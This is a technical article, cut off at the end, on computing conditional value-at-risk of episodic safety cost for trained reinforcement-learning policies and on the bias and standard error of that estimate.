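# Estimating the worst-case cost of a trained policy from many episodes: conditional value-at-risk and how far such estimates can be trusted

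## What does the CVaR of episodic cost measure, and how is it computed from a set of episodes?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk by averaging the worst outcomes of a random quantity. At a tail level of α = 0.1, it is the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. The measure comes from finance, where the random quantity is the loss on a portfolio and CVaR is also called expected shortfall or tail conditional expectation. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, researchers use CVaR to describe how much damage a trained system does in its worst runs.

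Training produces a policy: a rule that takes in the state of the environment and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one complete run of a policy, from the reset of the environment until the task ends or the time limit passes. Designers of safety tasks attach a cost to every step, separate from the reward. In the navigation tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, the robot incurs a cost of one for each kind of violation it commits in a step, such as entering a hazard zone. In the locomotion tasks the cost is one in every step in which the simulated body moves faster than a set limit. The episodic cost C is the plain sum over the episode,

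$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t ,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step t and T is the number of steps that the episode lasted. The budget d is the episodic cost that the task allows. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, test policies on both kinds of task with a limit of 1,000 steps and d = 25, so a walking robot may break its speed limit in 25 steps out of the 1,000.

C usually differs between two runs of the same policy. The robot may start in a different place, and the environment may rearrange its hazards and goal at each reset. The dynamics can be random, so that the same action in the same state leads to different next states, and many policies also choose their actions at random. Benchmarks differ in which of these they vary. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses one environment that changes only the robot's starting state and another that also moves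 the hazards and the goal. These sources of chance give C a probability distribution for each fixed policy, and everything defined below is a property of that distribution. A second training run yields a different policy with its own distribution.

### What the mean leaves out

Most methods for constrained reinforcement learning constrain only the expected episodic cost, E[C] ≤ d. Tetteh and Fleming give an example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but the worst 10% of its episodes average 100, four times the budget. A policy that incurs a cost of exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean and a CVaR of 10. A training method that sets its penalty by the gap between mean cost and budget would penalize both policies equally.

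The 90/10 policy is as bad as a policy with its mean can be. Costs here are never negative, so the worst α fraction of episodes cannot carry more than all of the cost, and therefore

$$\mathrm{E}[C] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \;\le\; \mathrm{E}[C]/\alpha .$$

At α = 0.1, the CVaR is between one and ten times the mean. If the true mean is 2.5 or less, the CVaR is within a budget of 25 and doesn't need to be measured. If the true mean is between 2.5 and 25, the mean alone isn't enough to tell whether the CVaR is within that budget.

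Trained policies do come close to the upper end. Yang and colleagues ran 300 test episodes for SAC-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that penalises expected cost, with a budget of 15. The mean cost was 14.3, and the worst 30 episodes averaged 141.8. Those 30 episodes therefore account for about 99% of the total cost, and the other 270 average roughly 0.1 each. The 300 episodes came from three separately trained policies, 100 from each, so the high-cost ones could all come from a single bad policy.

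### Value-at-risk, and the average beyond it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost at which the worst α fraction of episodes begins. Write F(x) for the probability that C is at most x. Then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{x : F(x) \ge 1-\alpha\} .$$

(The finance literature usually states the confidence level, 0.9 or 0.95, where α here is 0.1 or 0.05.) VaR is the cost at which the tail begins, and it doesn't measure how high the costs in the tail are. If the worst 5% of costs were ten times larger, VaR at α = 0.1 would not change.

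CVaR repairs this by averaging VaR over all the levels from 0 up to α, which is the same as averaging the quantiles of C over the top α of the distribution:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest cost x with F(x) ≥ u. For the 90/10 policy the quantile is 0 for every u up to 0.9 and 100 above that. The integral from 0.9 to 1 is 10, and dividing by 0.1 gives 100.

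There is a second way to write the same number, which looks less natural at first and turns out to be more useful. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(C-z)^+\big] \right\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. To see why, start with a low threshold z and raise it slightly. The first term grows by the amount of the increase. The second term shrinks by that amount times P(C > z)/α. As long as more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than z, the second effect wins and the total falls; once fewer than α do, the total rises. The turning point is the VaR. At that point the expression is the VaR plus the average excess over it, taken across the worst α of episodes, and that is the tail average.

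They were interested in choosing portfolios. The formula is convex in z, so a solver can minimise CVaR over portfolios and z together without finding the VaR first. An evaluator with a fixed policy doesn't need that shortcut, but the formula is still useful because it gives the right answer when many episodes have exactly the same cost.

### Ties and discrete costs

Safety costs are mostly whole numbers, and a decent policy produces many zeros, so ties are normal. The definition most people would write first, "the mean of the costs above VaR", fails when costs are tied.

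If a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 5% of its episodes and 0 in the other 95%, its VaR at α = 0.1 is 0. The average of the worst 10% is 50, because that tenth consists of the 5% of episodes at 100 and another 5% at 0. Averaging only the costs strictly above VaR gives 100 instead, and averaging the costs at or above VaR gives 5, because that includes every episode. The minimisation formula also gives 50, since its value at z = 0 is 0 + 5/0.1 = 50 and any other z gives more.

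Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, work through an example of just this shape, with a risky bond that defaults with a probability smaller than α. They wanted an exact version of "average loss in the worst 100α% cases", and they got it by adding a correction term to the naive mean. Turned from profits into costs, with v for the VaR, their expression reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big( \mathrm{E}\big[C\,\mathbf{1}_{\{C\ge v\}}\big] + v\,\big(\alpha - P(C\ge v)\big) \Big),$$

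where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\{C\ge v\}}$ is 1 for episodes that cost at least v and 0 for the others. If the episodes at or above v make up more than α of the total, the second term is zero or negative and takes the surplus back out, at price v. They proved that this equals both the average of quantiles and the minimum over z, for any distribution with a finite mean.

The 1999 proof had assumed a continuous distribution and put off the general case. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, supplied it. When a lump of probability sits exactly at the VaR, CVaR lies between the two naive means: at least the mean of costs at or above VaR, and at most the mean of costs strictly above it. It is a weighted average of the VaR and the strictly-above mean, with weight

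$$\lambda = \frac{F(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) - (1-\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

on the VaR. In the 5% example λ = (0.95 − 0.90)/0.1 = 0.5, and half of 0 plus half of 100 is 50. Their phrase for this is that CVaR "splits the atom": it uses as much of the lump as it needs to fill up the worst α and discards the remainder. The minimisation formula does the same thing without any case distinctions. Every slice of the worst α counts at z, and only the slices that lie strictly above z add an excess on top.

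Another defect of the naive means is that they jump when α changes slightly. In the example, lowering α from 5.1% to 4.9% moves the VaR from 0 to 100, which raises the mean of costs at or above VaR from 5 to 100. CVaR rises only from 98 to 100.

Much of the reinforcement-learning literature, including Yang and colleagues' 2021 paper, defines CVaR with the shortcut E[C | C ≥ VaR]. This is correct if the cost has a positive density around the VaR, a condition Hong, Hu and Liu (2014) state in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*. A count of violations has no density, so the shortcut can give the wrong value. In practice this matters little, because evaluators mostly sort their episodes by cost and average a fixed number of the worst, which is the right calculation even when the written definition is wrong.

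### From a set of episodes to an estimate

The empirical CVaR applies the definition to a sample, as if the n observed episodes were the whole distribution.

1. Fix the policy and run n independent episodes. Record the total cost of each.
2. Sort the totals from largest to smallest, $C_{[1]} \ge C_{[2]} \ge \dots \ge C_{[n]}$.
3. Compute the tail count k = αn.
4. If k is a whole number, average the k largest costs. If it isn't, let m be the whole part of k, add up the m largest costs, add the fraction k − m of the next one, and divide by k.

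As a formula,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} C_{[i]} + (\alpha n - m)\,C_{[m+1]} \right).$$

With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, as in Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation, k is exactly ten and the last term disappears. Fractions turn up with less convenient numbers. Suppose that 25 episodes produce fourteen zeros and then

2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 40, 62, 118.

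The mean is 288/25 = 11.5, within a budget of 25. For α = 0.1 the tail count is 2.5. The two worst episodes count in full and the third-worst counts by half:

$$\frac{118 + 62 + \tfrac12\cdot 40}{2.5} = \frac{200}{2.5} = 80 .$$

For a sample, the expectation in the minimisation formula becomes an average over the n episodes. The expression to minimise is then z plus 1/(αn) times the total amount by which episode costs exceed z, where αn = 2.5.

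| z | Episodes above z | Total excess over z | z + excess / 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 3 | 163 | 84.2 |
| 30 | 3 | 130 | 82.0 |
| 40 | 2 | 100 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 80 | 82.0 |
| 62 | 1 | 56 | 84.4 |

The minimum is 80, at z = 40, the cost of the third-worst episode. Raising z lowers the value when z is just below 40, because three episodes cost more than z and αn is only 2.5, but increases it just above 40, where only two episodes do. Hong and colleagues note that the sample VaR always attains the minimum, so no search is needed. The sample VaR is the cost in position (1 − α)n, counting up from the smallest and rounding the position up if necessary. Here the position is 22.5, which rounds up to 23, and the 23rd of the 25 costs is 40.

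Some code rounds the tail count instead. On this list, rounding down to two episodes gives 90, and rounding up to three gives 73.3. These are also the two naive means, of costs strictly above 40 and of costs at or above 40, so the correct value lies between them, as the 2002 theorem requires. The difference of about 17 is large, though it shrinks as n grows. Acerbi and Tasche proved that even the rounded-down average converges to the true CVaR with probability one, with no condition on ties.

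VaR has no such guarantee. Under the 90/10 policy, exactly 10% of episodes cost more than z for any z between 0 and 100, so the minimisation formula gives 100 for all of these values, and any of them could be taken as the VaR. The definition above gives the lowest, 0. But the sample VaR will keep switching between 0 and 100 however many episodes the evaluator runs, while the average of the worst tenth converges to 100.

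Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe when the estimate at α = 0.1 is at most d. If the true CVaR is within budget, then so are the mean and the VaR, so at most one episode in ten exceeds the budget. Some episodes can still exceed it. If nine of the worst ten episodes cost 10 and the last costs 150, their average is 24 and the policy passes. The estimate is also random, so a fresh set of 100 episodes would give a somewhat different number.

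### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with it

**The tail that a critic predicts.** Several training algorithms use CVaR internally, and the figure they work with is a prediction. The algorithm of Yang and colleagues, worst-case soft actor-critic or WCSAC, trains a neural network called a safety critic to predict, for any state s and action a, the distribution of the cost still to come. The first version assumes a Gaussian distribution, so the predicted tail follows from a predicted mean Q(s, a) and variance V(s, a):

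$$\Gamma(s,a,\alpha) = Q(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)} ,$$

with φ and Φ the density and distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 0.1 the factor in front of the standard deviation is about 1.75. Training pushes this Γ below the budget at every step, which is a different requirement from a limit on the total of a whole episode.

The prediction can miss the measured tail for at least two reasons. One is that the critic assumes a Gaussian distribution. The 90/10 policy has mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so a Gaussian critic with both values exactly right would predict a tail of about 63, while the true value is 100.

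The other reason is discounting. The critic multiplies a cost that lies t steps ahead by γ to the power t, typically with γ = 0.99, and the evaluator's sum has no such weights. Consider an episode that incurs a cost of one in each of its first hundred steps. Seen from the start, its discounted cost is about 63. Move the same hundred violations to the last hundred of 1,000 steps and the discounted cost from the start is less than 0.01, though C is 100 both times. (From states late in the episode the critic would of course see those costs coming.)

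The budget then needs converting as well. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) spread it evenly over the episode in the journal version of the work, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*. This turns a budget of 25 into about 2.5 in discounted units for a full run of 1,000 steps. It also assumes equal cost at each step, which they acknowledge is not strictly correct.

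Their results show a gap between predicted and measured cost. On CarButton, a navigation task with a budget of 25, they trained the Gaussian version at α = 0.5, and the worst 500 of 1,000 test episodes had an average cost of 63. The penalty weight on cost had settled at a small value during training, which they think most likely means the algorithm estimated that the policy was safe. If so, the Gaussian shape can't fully explain the error. The measured mean alone was 58.5, already over the budget, so the predicted mean or the conversion from undiscounted to discounted cost must also have been wrong. A second version, whose critic learns the quantiles directly, had a measured cost of 20.1 on the same task.

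Some algorithms also compute an empirical CVaR from recent training episodes and adjust the penalty accordingly. In one of the variants that Tetteh and Fleming tried, the window held ten episodes, so at α = 0.1 the estimate was the highest cost among the last ten. The policy also changes during such a window, so the estimate doesn't describe any single policy.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study **iterated CVaR**, which applies CVaR anew at every step. They define it for rewards. For costs, the value of a state is the cost incurred there plus the CVaR of the next state's value, taken over the possible next states. The calculation runs backwards from the last step, as if the environment always moved to one of the worst α fraction of next states.

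Iterated CVaR can be far more pessimistic than the CVaR of the total. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of a cost of one, and α = 0.1. The worst tenth of episodes have an average total of about 2.8. Iterated CVaR is 10 because it assumes a cost of one at every step, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Du and colleagues argue for iterated CVaR where a catastrophic state is unacceptable at any stage, as with an unmanned helicopter flying near people. They leave CVaR of the total to settings like finance, where a bad outcome costs more but isn't fatal. Computing iterated CVaR requires the distribution of next states at each state along the way, so a list of episode totals is not enough.

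As α goes to 0, CVaR tends to the largest cost the policy can incur. The largest cost in a sample is only a lower bound on that cost. The empirical CVaR from n episodes equals the sample maximum when αn is one or less, so an evaluator who runs 100 episodes and reports CVaR at α = 0.01 is reporting the cost of the worst episode.

### What an evaluator has to report

A CVaR figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator ran the episodes, including how they chose the policy's actions. Many algorithms train a policy that outputs a distribution over actions, and the evaluator can either sample from it or always take its mean. Tetteh and Fleming take the mean, which removes one source of variation between episodes but also means their figure describes the deterministic policy. If the system will sample its actions in use, the test should sample them too.

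When each step costs at most one, an episode can't cost more than its number of steps, so the maximum is 1,000 for a 1,000-step episode and 400 for a 400-step episode. Tetteh and Fleming point out that McCarthy and colleagues (2025) had already published episodic tails for two tasks of the same family, but on modified versions with 400 steps, a budget of 10, and α = 0.5 and 0.25. Those figures therefore aren't comparable with a CVaR at α = 0.1 over 1,000 steps.

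Early termination is easier to overlook. If an episode stops when the robot falls over, cost stops accumulating too, so a failed run can be recorded as a low-cost one. One of the toy environments in Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper is designed to produce this effect. A simulated spy can run up to 100 missions, each with some cost, but has to retire after five if the average reward so far is too low. The costs then form two clusters, and the low-cost cluster consists of the spies who had to retire early. The protocol in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* counts cost only up to termination or the time limit. This convention is reasonable, but readers need to know about it, and a count of the episodes that ended early would help. The same protocol lists the evaluation seeds, the numbers that fix the randomness of each test episode (1000 + i for episode i), so that others can replay the same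 layouts.

The evaluator should also report α and the number of episodes, n. For the SAC-Lagrangian test with a mean of 14.3, Yang and colleagues report a CVaR of 15.9 at α = 0.9, 28.6 at α = 0.5 and 141.8 at α = 0.1, all from the same 300 episodes and against the same budget of 15. Depending on α, the CVaR is just above the budget or more than nine times the budget. The estimate uses only αn of the episodes, which at α = 0.1 means 30 in that test and ten in an evaluation of 100 episodes. If the episodes come from several trained policies, the evaluator should also say whether they were pooled before sorting or whether CVaR was computed separately for each policy. For example, if one policy always costs 0 and another always costs 50, pooling equal numbers of their episodes gives a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1, while computing it for each policy and averaging gives 25.

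## How far can the estimate be from the true value?

If thousands of evaluators each ran the same policy for 100 episodes, their CVaR estimates would vary, and the standard error is the standard deviation of those estimates. Their average would also fall below the true CVaR, by an amount called the bias. The bias is usually smaller than the standard error, but it makes the policy look safer than it is, and averaging repeated tests of the same size doesn't remove it.

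Suppose that episodic cost follows an exponential distribution with mean 10, so that the chance of a cost above x is $e^{-x/10}$. We can then calculate the VaR and CVaR exactly. (Real safety costs are not smooth like this, which matters below.) At α = 0.1, the VaR is the cost v with $e^{-v/10} = 0.1$, which is 10 ln 10 = 23.0. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so among the episodes that cost more than 23.0, the excess is also exponential with mean 10. The true CVaR is therefore 23.0 + 10 = 33.0.

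### Why the estimate is too low on average

The proof starts from the minimisation formula. Write F for the distribution of episodic cost and $L_z(F)$ for the expression that the formula minimises over z:

$$L_z(F) = z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{E}_F\big[(C-z)^+\big] .$$

For a fixed z, $L_z$ is linear in the distribution. If a weighted coin decides whether an episode comes from F or from another distribution G, the expected excess over z is the weighted average of the two expected excesses. A minimum of linear functions is concave, because one z has to serve the whole mixture, while F and G taken separately can each have the z that suits them best:

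$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\tau F + (1-\tau) G) \;\ge\; \tau\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) + (1-\tau)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) .$$

The empirical distribution $\hat F_n$ puts a weight of 1/n on each observed cost. It differs from sample to sample, but on average it equals F, since the expected share of episodes that cost at most x is F(x). Jensen's inequality holds that the average value of a concave function is at most its value at the average. So

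$$\mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat F_n)\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) .$$

The same result follows without Jensen. Let v be the true VaR. Then

$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\min_z L_z(\hat F_n)\Big] \;\le\; \mathrm{E}\big[L_v(\hat F_n)\big] = L_v(F) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F) .$$

If an evaluator knew the threshold v, using it would give an unbiased estimate. In practice, the evaluator takes the threshold from the sample, and it is always the one that gives the lowest possible estimate for that sample.

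This version of the proof takes expectations one episode at a time, so it doesn't assume independence. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, likewise conclude from an older theorem on trimmed means that the downward bias holds for any sample whose members all have the same distribution, even if they depend on each other.

CVaR is concave under mixing of distributions, although textbooks usually call it a *convex* risk measure. They mean convexity in the outcomes, as when an investor holds half of each of two portfolios. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) illustrates the difference with variance. Combining two random losses diversifies and lowers the variance, but throwing a die to decide which of two models applies raises it. Concavity under mixing matters here because a sample of episodes is a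 random draw of a distribution. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) derives this property for a large class of risk measures that includes CVaR, and finds that VaR lacks it. The sample VaR can therefore err in either direction. When Kim and Hardy estimated the 99% quantile of a simulated put-option loss from 200 values, one common estimator was 7.6% too low on average and another was 4.7% too high.

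### The size of the bias

For exponential costs the expected estimate has a closed form. Sort n costs. The smallest has mean 10/n, and by the lack of memory the gap up to the next one has mean 10/(n − 1), then 10/(n − 2), and so on. Adding these gaps up to the cost just below the k worst gives $10(H_n - H_k)$, where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$ is the m-th harmonic number. The k worst costs exceed that one by 10 on average. The expected estimate is therefore

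$$\mathrm{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] = 10\,(1 + H_n - H_k) .$$

The expected estimate is 32.6 with 100 episodes and k = 10, a bias of −0.4. With 20 episodes and k = 2, it is 31.0, a bias of −2.0.

For other smooth distributions there is an approximation. Gribkova, Su and Wang (2026), in *Asymptotic Expansion and Bounds for the Bias of Empirical Tail Value-at-Risk*, proved that

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{1-\alpha}{2\,n\,f(v)} ,$$

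where f(v) is the probability density of the cost at the VaR. They require a finite CVaR, a very mild condition on the lower tail that costs bounded below always meet, and a density that is continuous and positive around v.

The expression above follows from the minimisation formula. As a function of z, $L_z(F)$ is smallest at v, where its curvature is f(v)/α. The sample VaR differs from v by a random error with variance roughly $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n f(v)^2)$. Multiplying this variance by half the curvature gives the average amount by which the sample minimum falls below the value at v, which is the expression above.

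In the example f(v) = 0.01, so the approximation is −45/n, which gives −0.45 for 100 episodes and −2.25 for 20, close to the exact values. Costs spread evenly between 0 and 100 have the same density of 0.01 at their VaR of 90. Kim and Hardy's exact formula for the uniform distribution gives a bias of −0.45 for 100 such episodes, almost the same as in the exponential case, although the true CVaR is now 95. The bias grows as episodes are spread more thinly around the threshold. Heavier tails and a smaller α usually thin the spread there and so increase the bias.

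Gribkova and colleagues compared the approximation with exact values for Pareto distributions, a standard model of heavy tails, and found a visible gap only at their smallest sample size, 100. For 2,167 Danish fire-insurance losses at α = 0.05, they estimated the bias at about −0.1, or 0.4% of the estimated CVaR of 24. They also showed that rounding the tail count up when αn isn't a whole number adds to the downward bias.

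The bias shrinks at a different rate for whole-number costs, because they have no density. In *Bounds for the bias of the empirical CTE*, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2010) showed that when the VaR is an isolated value, as it is for such costs, the bias either vanishes exponentially fast or shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$. The second rate is slower than the $1/n$ of the smooth case. (CTE, conditional tail expectation, is the actuaries' name for CVaR.)

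Both outcomes appear in policies from the previous section. One policy costs 100 in 5% of its episodes and 0 otherwise, so its true CVaR is 50. If K of 100 episodes are bad, the estimate is 10K, capped at 100. The cap matters only when K exceeds 10, which is rare, and the bias is −0.2. The 90/10 policy has bad episodes 10% of the time and a true CVaR of 100, and the cap applies in about half of all evaluations. Samples with fewer than ten bad episodes give estimates below 100, and the cap prevents any estimate above 100 from offsetting them. The expected estimate is therefore 88, a bias of −12. With 10,000 episodes the bias is still about −1.2.

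An exact match between α and the share of bad episodes is a coincidence, but a near match has much the same effect. If 11% of episodes are bad, the bias with 100 episodes is about −8. This bias matters in practice because evaluators most want a tail estimate for policies with a distinct failure mode of roughly this frequency.

### Correcting the bias

No method removes the bias completely without assuming something about the shape of the distribution. Ko, Russo and Shyamalkumar (2009) proved in *A Note on Nonparametric Estimation of the CTE* (ASTIN Bulletin) that no unbiased nonparametric estimator of CVaR exists for continuous costs.

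The reason is easiest to see for a policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 100, with probability q of 100. At α = 0.1 its CVaR is 1,000q up to q = 0.1 and stays at 100 from there on, so it has a kink as a function of q. Whatever rule an evaluator uses to turn n episode costs into an estimate, the expected value of the result is a polynomial in q of degree at most n, and polynomials have no kinks. (Knowing the shape changes this. If costs are known to be exponential, 3.303 times the sample mean is unbiased.)

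An evaluator can correct part of the bias. Ko and colleagues derived a closed form for its leading term and proposed estimating that term from the data and subtracting it. The only unknown in the expression that Gribkova and colleagues prove is f(v), which an evaluator can estimate by smoothing the observed costs around the sample VaR.

The main alternative is the bootstrap. The evaluator draws n costs with replacement from the n observed ones, computes the CVaR of this resample, repeats this many times and averages the results. The observed sample now stands in for the true distribution, so the concavity argument applies again and the average falls below the original estimate. The evaluator uses this shortfall as an estimate of the bias and adds it to the original estimate. Kim and Hardy proved that the correction always goes in the right direction when αn is a whole number, provided there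 are enough resamples to average out the resampling noise. Gribkova and colleagues used 1,000 resamples per bias estimate and still occasionally got one with the wrong sign.

Kim and Hardy tested the correction on three loss models, drawing 20,000 samples of 200 values from each. At α = 0.05, the tail of each sample contains ten values, the same number as for 100 episodes at α = 0.1. The root mean square error in the table combines bias and standard error, and all figures are percentages of the true CVaR.

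| Loss model | Bias, plain | Total error, plain | Bias, corrected | Total error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put option, lognormal prices | −2.68 | 17.10 | 0.00 | 17.27 |
| Put option, two market regimes | −2.08 | 12.85 | 0.01 | 12.95 |
| Pareto | −1.32 | 18.03 | 0.06 | 18.31 |

The correction removed almost all of the bias but slightly increased the total error each time, because the correction is itself a noisy estimate. A rule of thumb from the bootstrap literature is to correct only if the estimated bias exceeds a quarter of the standard error. In the exponential example, the ratio is about 0.1 with 100 episodes and just over 0.2 with 20, so by this rule the estimate should not be corrected in either case. Reporting the bootstrap average as the estimate is a mistake because it contains the bias twice. In the lognormal model, it was 5.4% too low.

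Ahn and Shyamalkumar (2010), in *An asymptotic analysis of the bootstrap bias correction for the empirical cte*, argue that the bootstrap (resampling) correction is approximately a density-smoothing correction with too little smoothing, which leaves less bias but adds more variance. Neither method is dependable in small samples. When Gribkova and colleagues estimated the density from 100 or 300 values, their bias figures were often far from the exact ones, and a policy like the 90/10 one has no density to estimate.

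### The standard error

The variance of the estimate follows from the same formula. The function $L_z$ is flat at its minimum, so using the sample VaR in place of v changes the result only slightly. Apart from a remainder that shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, as Hong and colleagues report, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \approx v + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - v)^+ ,$$

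which is an ordinary average over n independent episodes. (Gribkova and colleagues prove that the remainder never raises the estimate. Its mean is the bias.)

It remains to find the variance of one term of the sum. With probability α the episode costs more than v. The excess then has mean CVaR − VaR, which we can shorten to m, and variance s² = Var(C | C > VaR). With probability 1 − α the excess is zero. The mean of $(C-v)^+$ is therefore αm, its mean square is α(s² + m²), and its variance is α(s² + (1 − α)m²). Dividing by α²n gives

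$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C \mid C > \mathrm{VaR}) + (1-\alpha)(\mathrm{CVaR} - \mathrm{VaR})^2}{\alpha n} .$$

This is the formula that the actuaries Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived for large samples.

The conditional variance in the numerator measures the spread of costs inside the tail. Dividing it by αn gives the usual variance of an average of αn costs. The squared distance between CVaR and VaR enters because the evaluator doesn't know where the tail begins. The number of episodes above the true VaR has mean αn and variance α(1 − α)n, and each additional one raises the estimate by about (CVaR − VaR)/(αn). An evaluator who computes the standard deviation of the ten worst costs and divides it by √10 leaves out this second source of variance.

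In the exponential example the omission is large. The variance inside the tail is 100 and CVaR − VaR is 10, so the numerator is 100 + 90 = 190. With 100 episodes the standard error is √(190/10), or about 4.4, whereas the shortcut with the ten worst costs would give about 3.2. With 20 episodes the standard error is √(190/2), or about 9.7.

Because the gaps between sorted exponential costs are independent, we can also calculate the variance exactly. It is $100\,\big(\tfrac1k + \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{j^2}\big)$, which gives standard errors of 4.3 with ten tail episodes and 9.2 with two. The large-sample formula is close to the first value and overstates the second by about 6%.

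In practice, every quantity in the formula comes from the sample. The 25 costs in the previous section had an empirical CVaR of 80 and a sample VaR of 40. Only two costs exceed 40, by 78 and 22. The variance of the excess across all 25 episodes is 246.7, and dividing by α²n = 0.25 gives 987, so the standard error is about 31. This standard error is very rough because it depends on just two episodes above the VaR.

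Manistre and Hancock (2008), in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"*, describe a test on a ten-year put option whose true CVaR they could calculate. They simulated 1,000 outcomes, computed the estimate at α = 0.05 and its standard error from the formula, and repeated this 1,000 times. The true value was 13.80 and the average estimate was 13.70. The standard deviation of the estimates and the average standard error from the formula were both 1.63. Even with 50 outcomes in the tail, however, individual estimates ranged from 7.72 to 18.89, and their standard errors from 1.01 to 2.27. The 2005 paper reports similar checks on equity-linked annuities, whole life insurance and operational risks.

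Few evaluators can repeat a long simulation 1,000 times, so Manistre and Hancock also propose a check that takes less computation. They ran one model 5,000 times, drew 100 sub-samples of 1,000 runs each and computed the CVaR of every sub-sample. The standard deviation of these 100 values was 316. This is too small because the sub-samples overlap, which gives their estimates a correlation of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. Dividing by √0.8 corrects for this and gives about 354, compared with an average of 346 from the formula. The same check would work on a large set of stored episode costs, without new runs of the policy.

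### When the formula fails

The derivation assumes that episodes are independent, which replayed episodes are not. Suppose the policy and environment are deterministic once the seed is fixed, and an evaluator runs each of 50 seeds twice. The 100 recorded costs contain only 50 different values, so the standard error in the exponential example is 6.2, although the formula with n = 100 would give 4.4.

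Brazauskas, Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating conditional tail expectation with actuarial applications in view*, prove that the estimate converges to the true CVaR whenever the cost has a finite mean. For the estimate's errors to follow a normal distribution in large samples, they also require the cost to have a finite variance. A cost of at most one per step over at most 1,000 steps always has a finite variance, though it can still be very large.

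Smoothness near the VaR is the assumption that safety costs are most likely to violate. Brazauskas and colleagues assume a distribution function without a jump at the VaR, and Hong and colleagues assume a positive, smooth density around it. The cost distribution of the 90/10 policy meets neither condition. For 100 episodes, the formula gives a standard error of 30 if the VaR is set at 0 and of 0 if it is set at 100, while the true standard error is about 17. The errors are also asymmetric, because 55% of evaluations return exactly 100, the correct value, and the rest are too low.

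Ties do less harm if the group of equal costs extends well to both sides of the cut-off for the worst α. For the policy with 5% bad episodes, the sample VaR is almost always 0, which is correct, and only the number of bad episodes varies. The version of the formula with the variance of $(C-v)^+$ then gives 21.8, against a true standard error of 21.3. The version with Var(C | C > VaR) gives 15 if taken literally, because it then covers only the bad 5%. It gives the right answer if the tail also includes enough zero-cost episodes to make up the full 10%.

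### Averaging small evaluations and pooling their episodes

Bias falls in proportion to 1/n for smooth costs and the standard error in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so with enough episodes in one evaluation the bias stops mattering. This doesn't hold if the episodes come in small batches and the evaluator computes a CVaR for each batch and averages the results. Averaging M independent estimates divides their variance by M, but every one of them has the same expected value, so the average has it too. If the batches all come from the same policy, the evaluator can instead pool all the episodes and compute a single CVaR. This reduces both errors. (Pooling episodes from differently trained policies changes the quantity being estimated.)

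The exact figures for the exponential example, with a true CVaR of 33.0, are as follows.

| Total episodes | Bias, average of 20-episode estimates | Standard error | Bias, pooled episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −2.05 | 9.20 | −2.05 | 9.20 |
| 100 | −2.05 | 4.11 | −0.44 | 4.30 |
| 1,000 | −2.05 | 1.30 | −0.04 | 1.38 |
| 10,000 | −2.05 | 0.41 | −0.005 | 0.44 |

At 100 episodes the choice hardly matters, because the scatter is much larger than the bias either way. At 10,000 episodes the average of small estimates is about 31.0, five of its own standard errors below the true value. An evaluator who checked only how closely the batches agree would think this figure very precise.

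Small batches are common during training. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, tried a ten-episode window, in which the estimate at α = 0.1 is the largest cost. If costs were exponential with mean 10, the estimate would average 29.3 and would fall below the true value of 33.0 in 69% of windows. With a budget of 25, the policy would appear to be within budget in 42% of windows, compared with about 3% of pooled tests of 100 episodes.

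## How many episodes are enough?

The variance formula turns directly into a planning rule. Write V for its numerator, Var(C | C > VaR) + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)², so that the squared standard error is V/(αn). An evaluator who wants a standard error of at most a fraction r of the CVaR then needs

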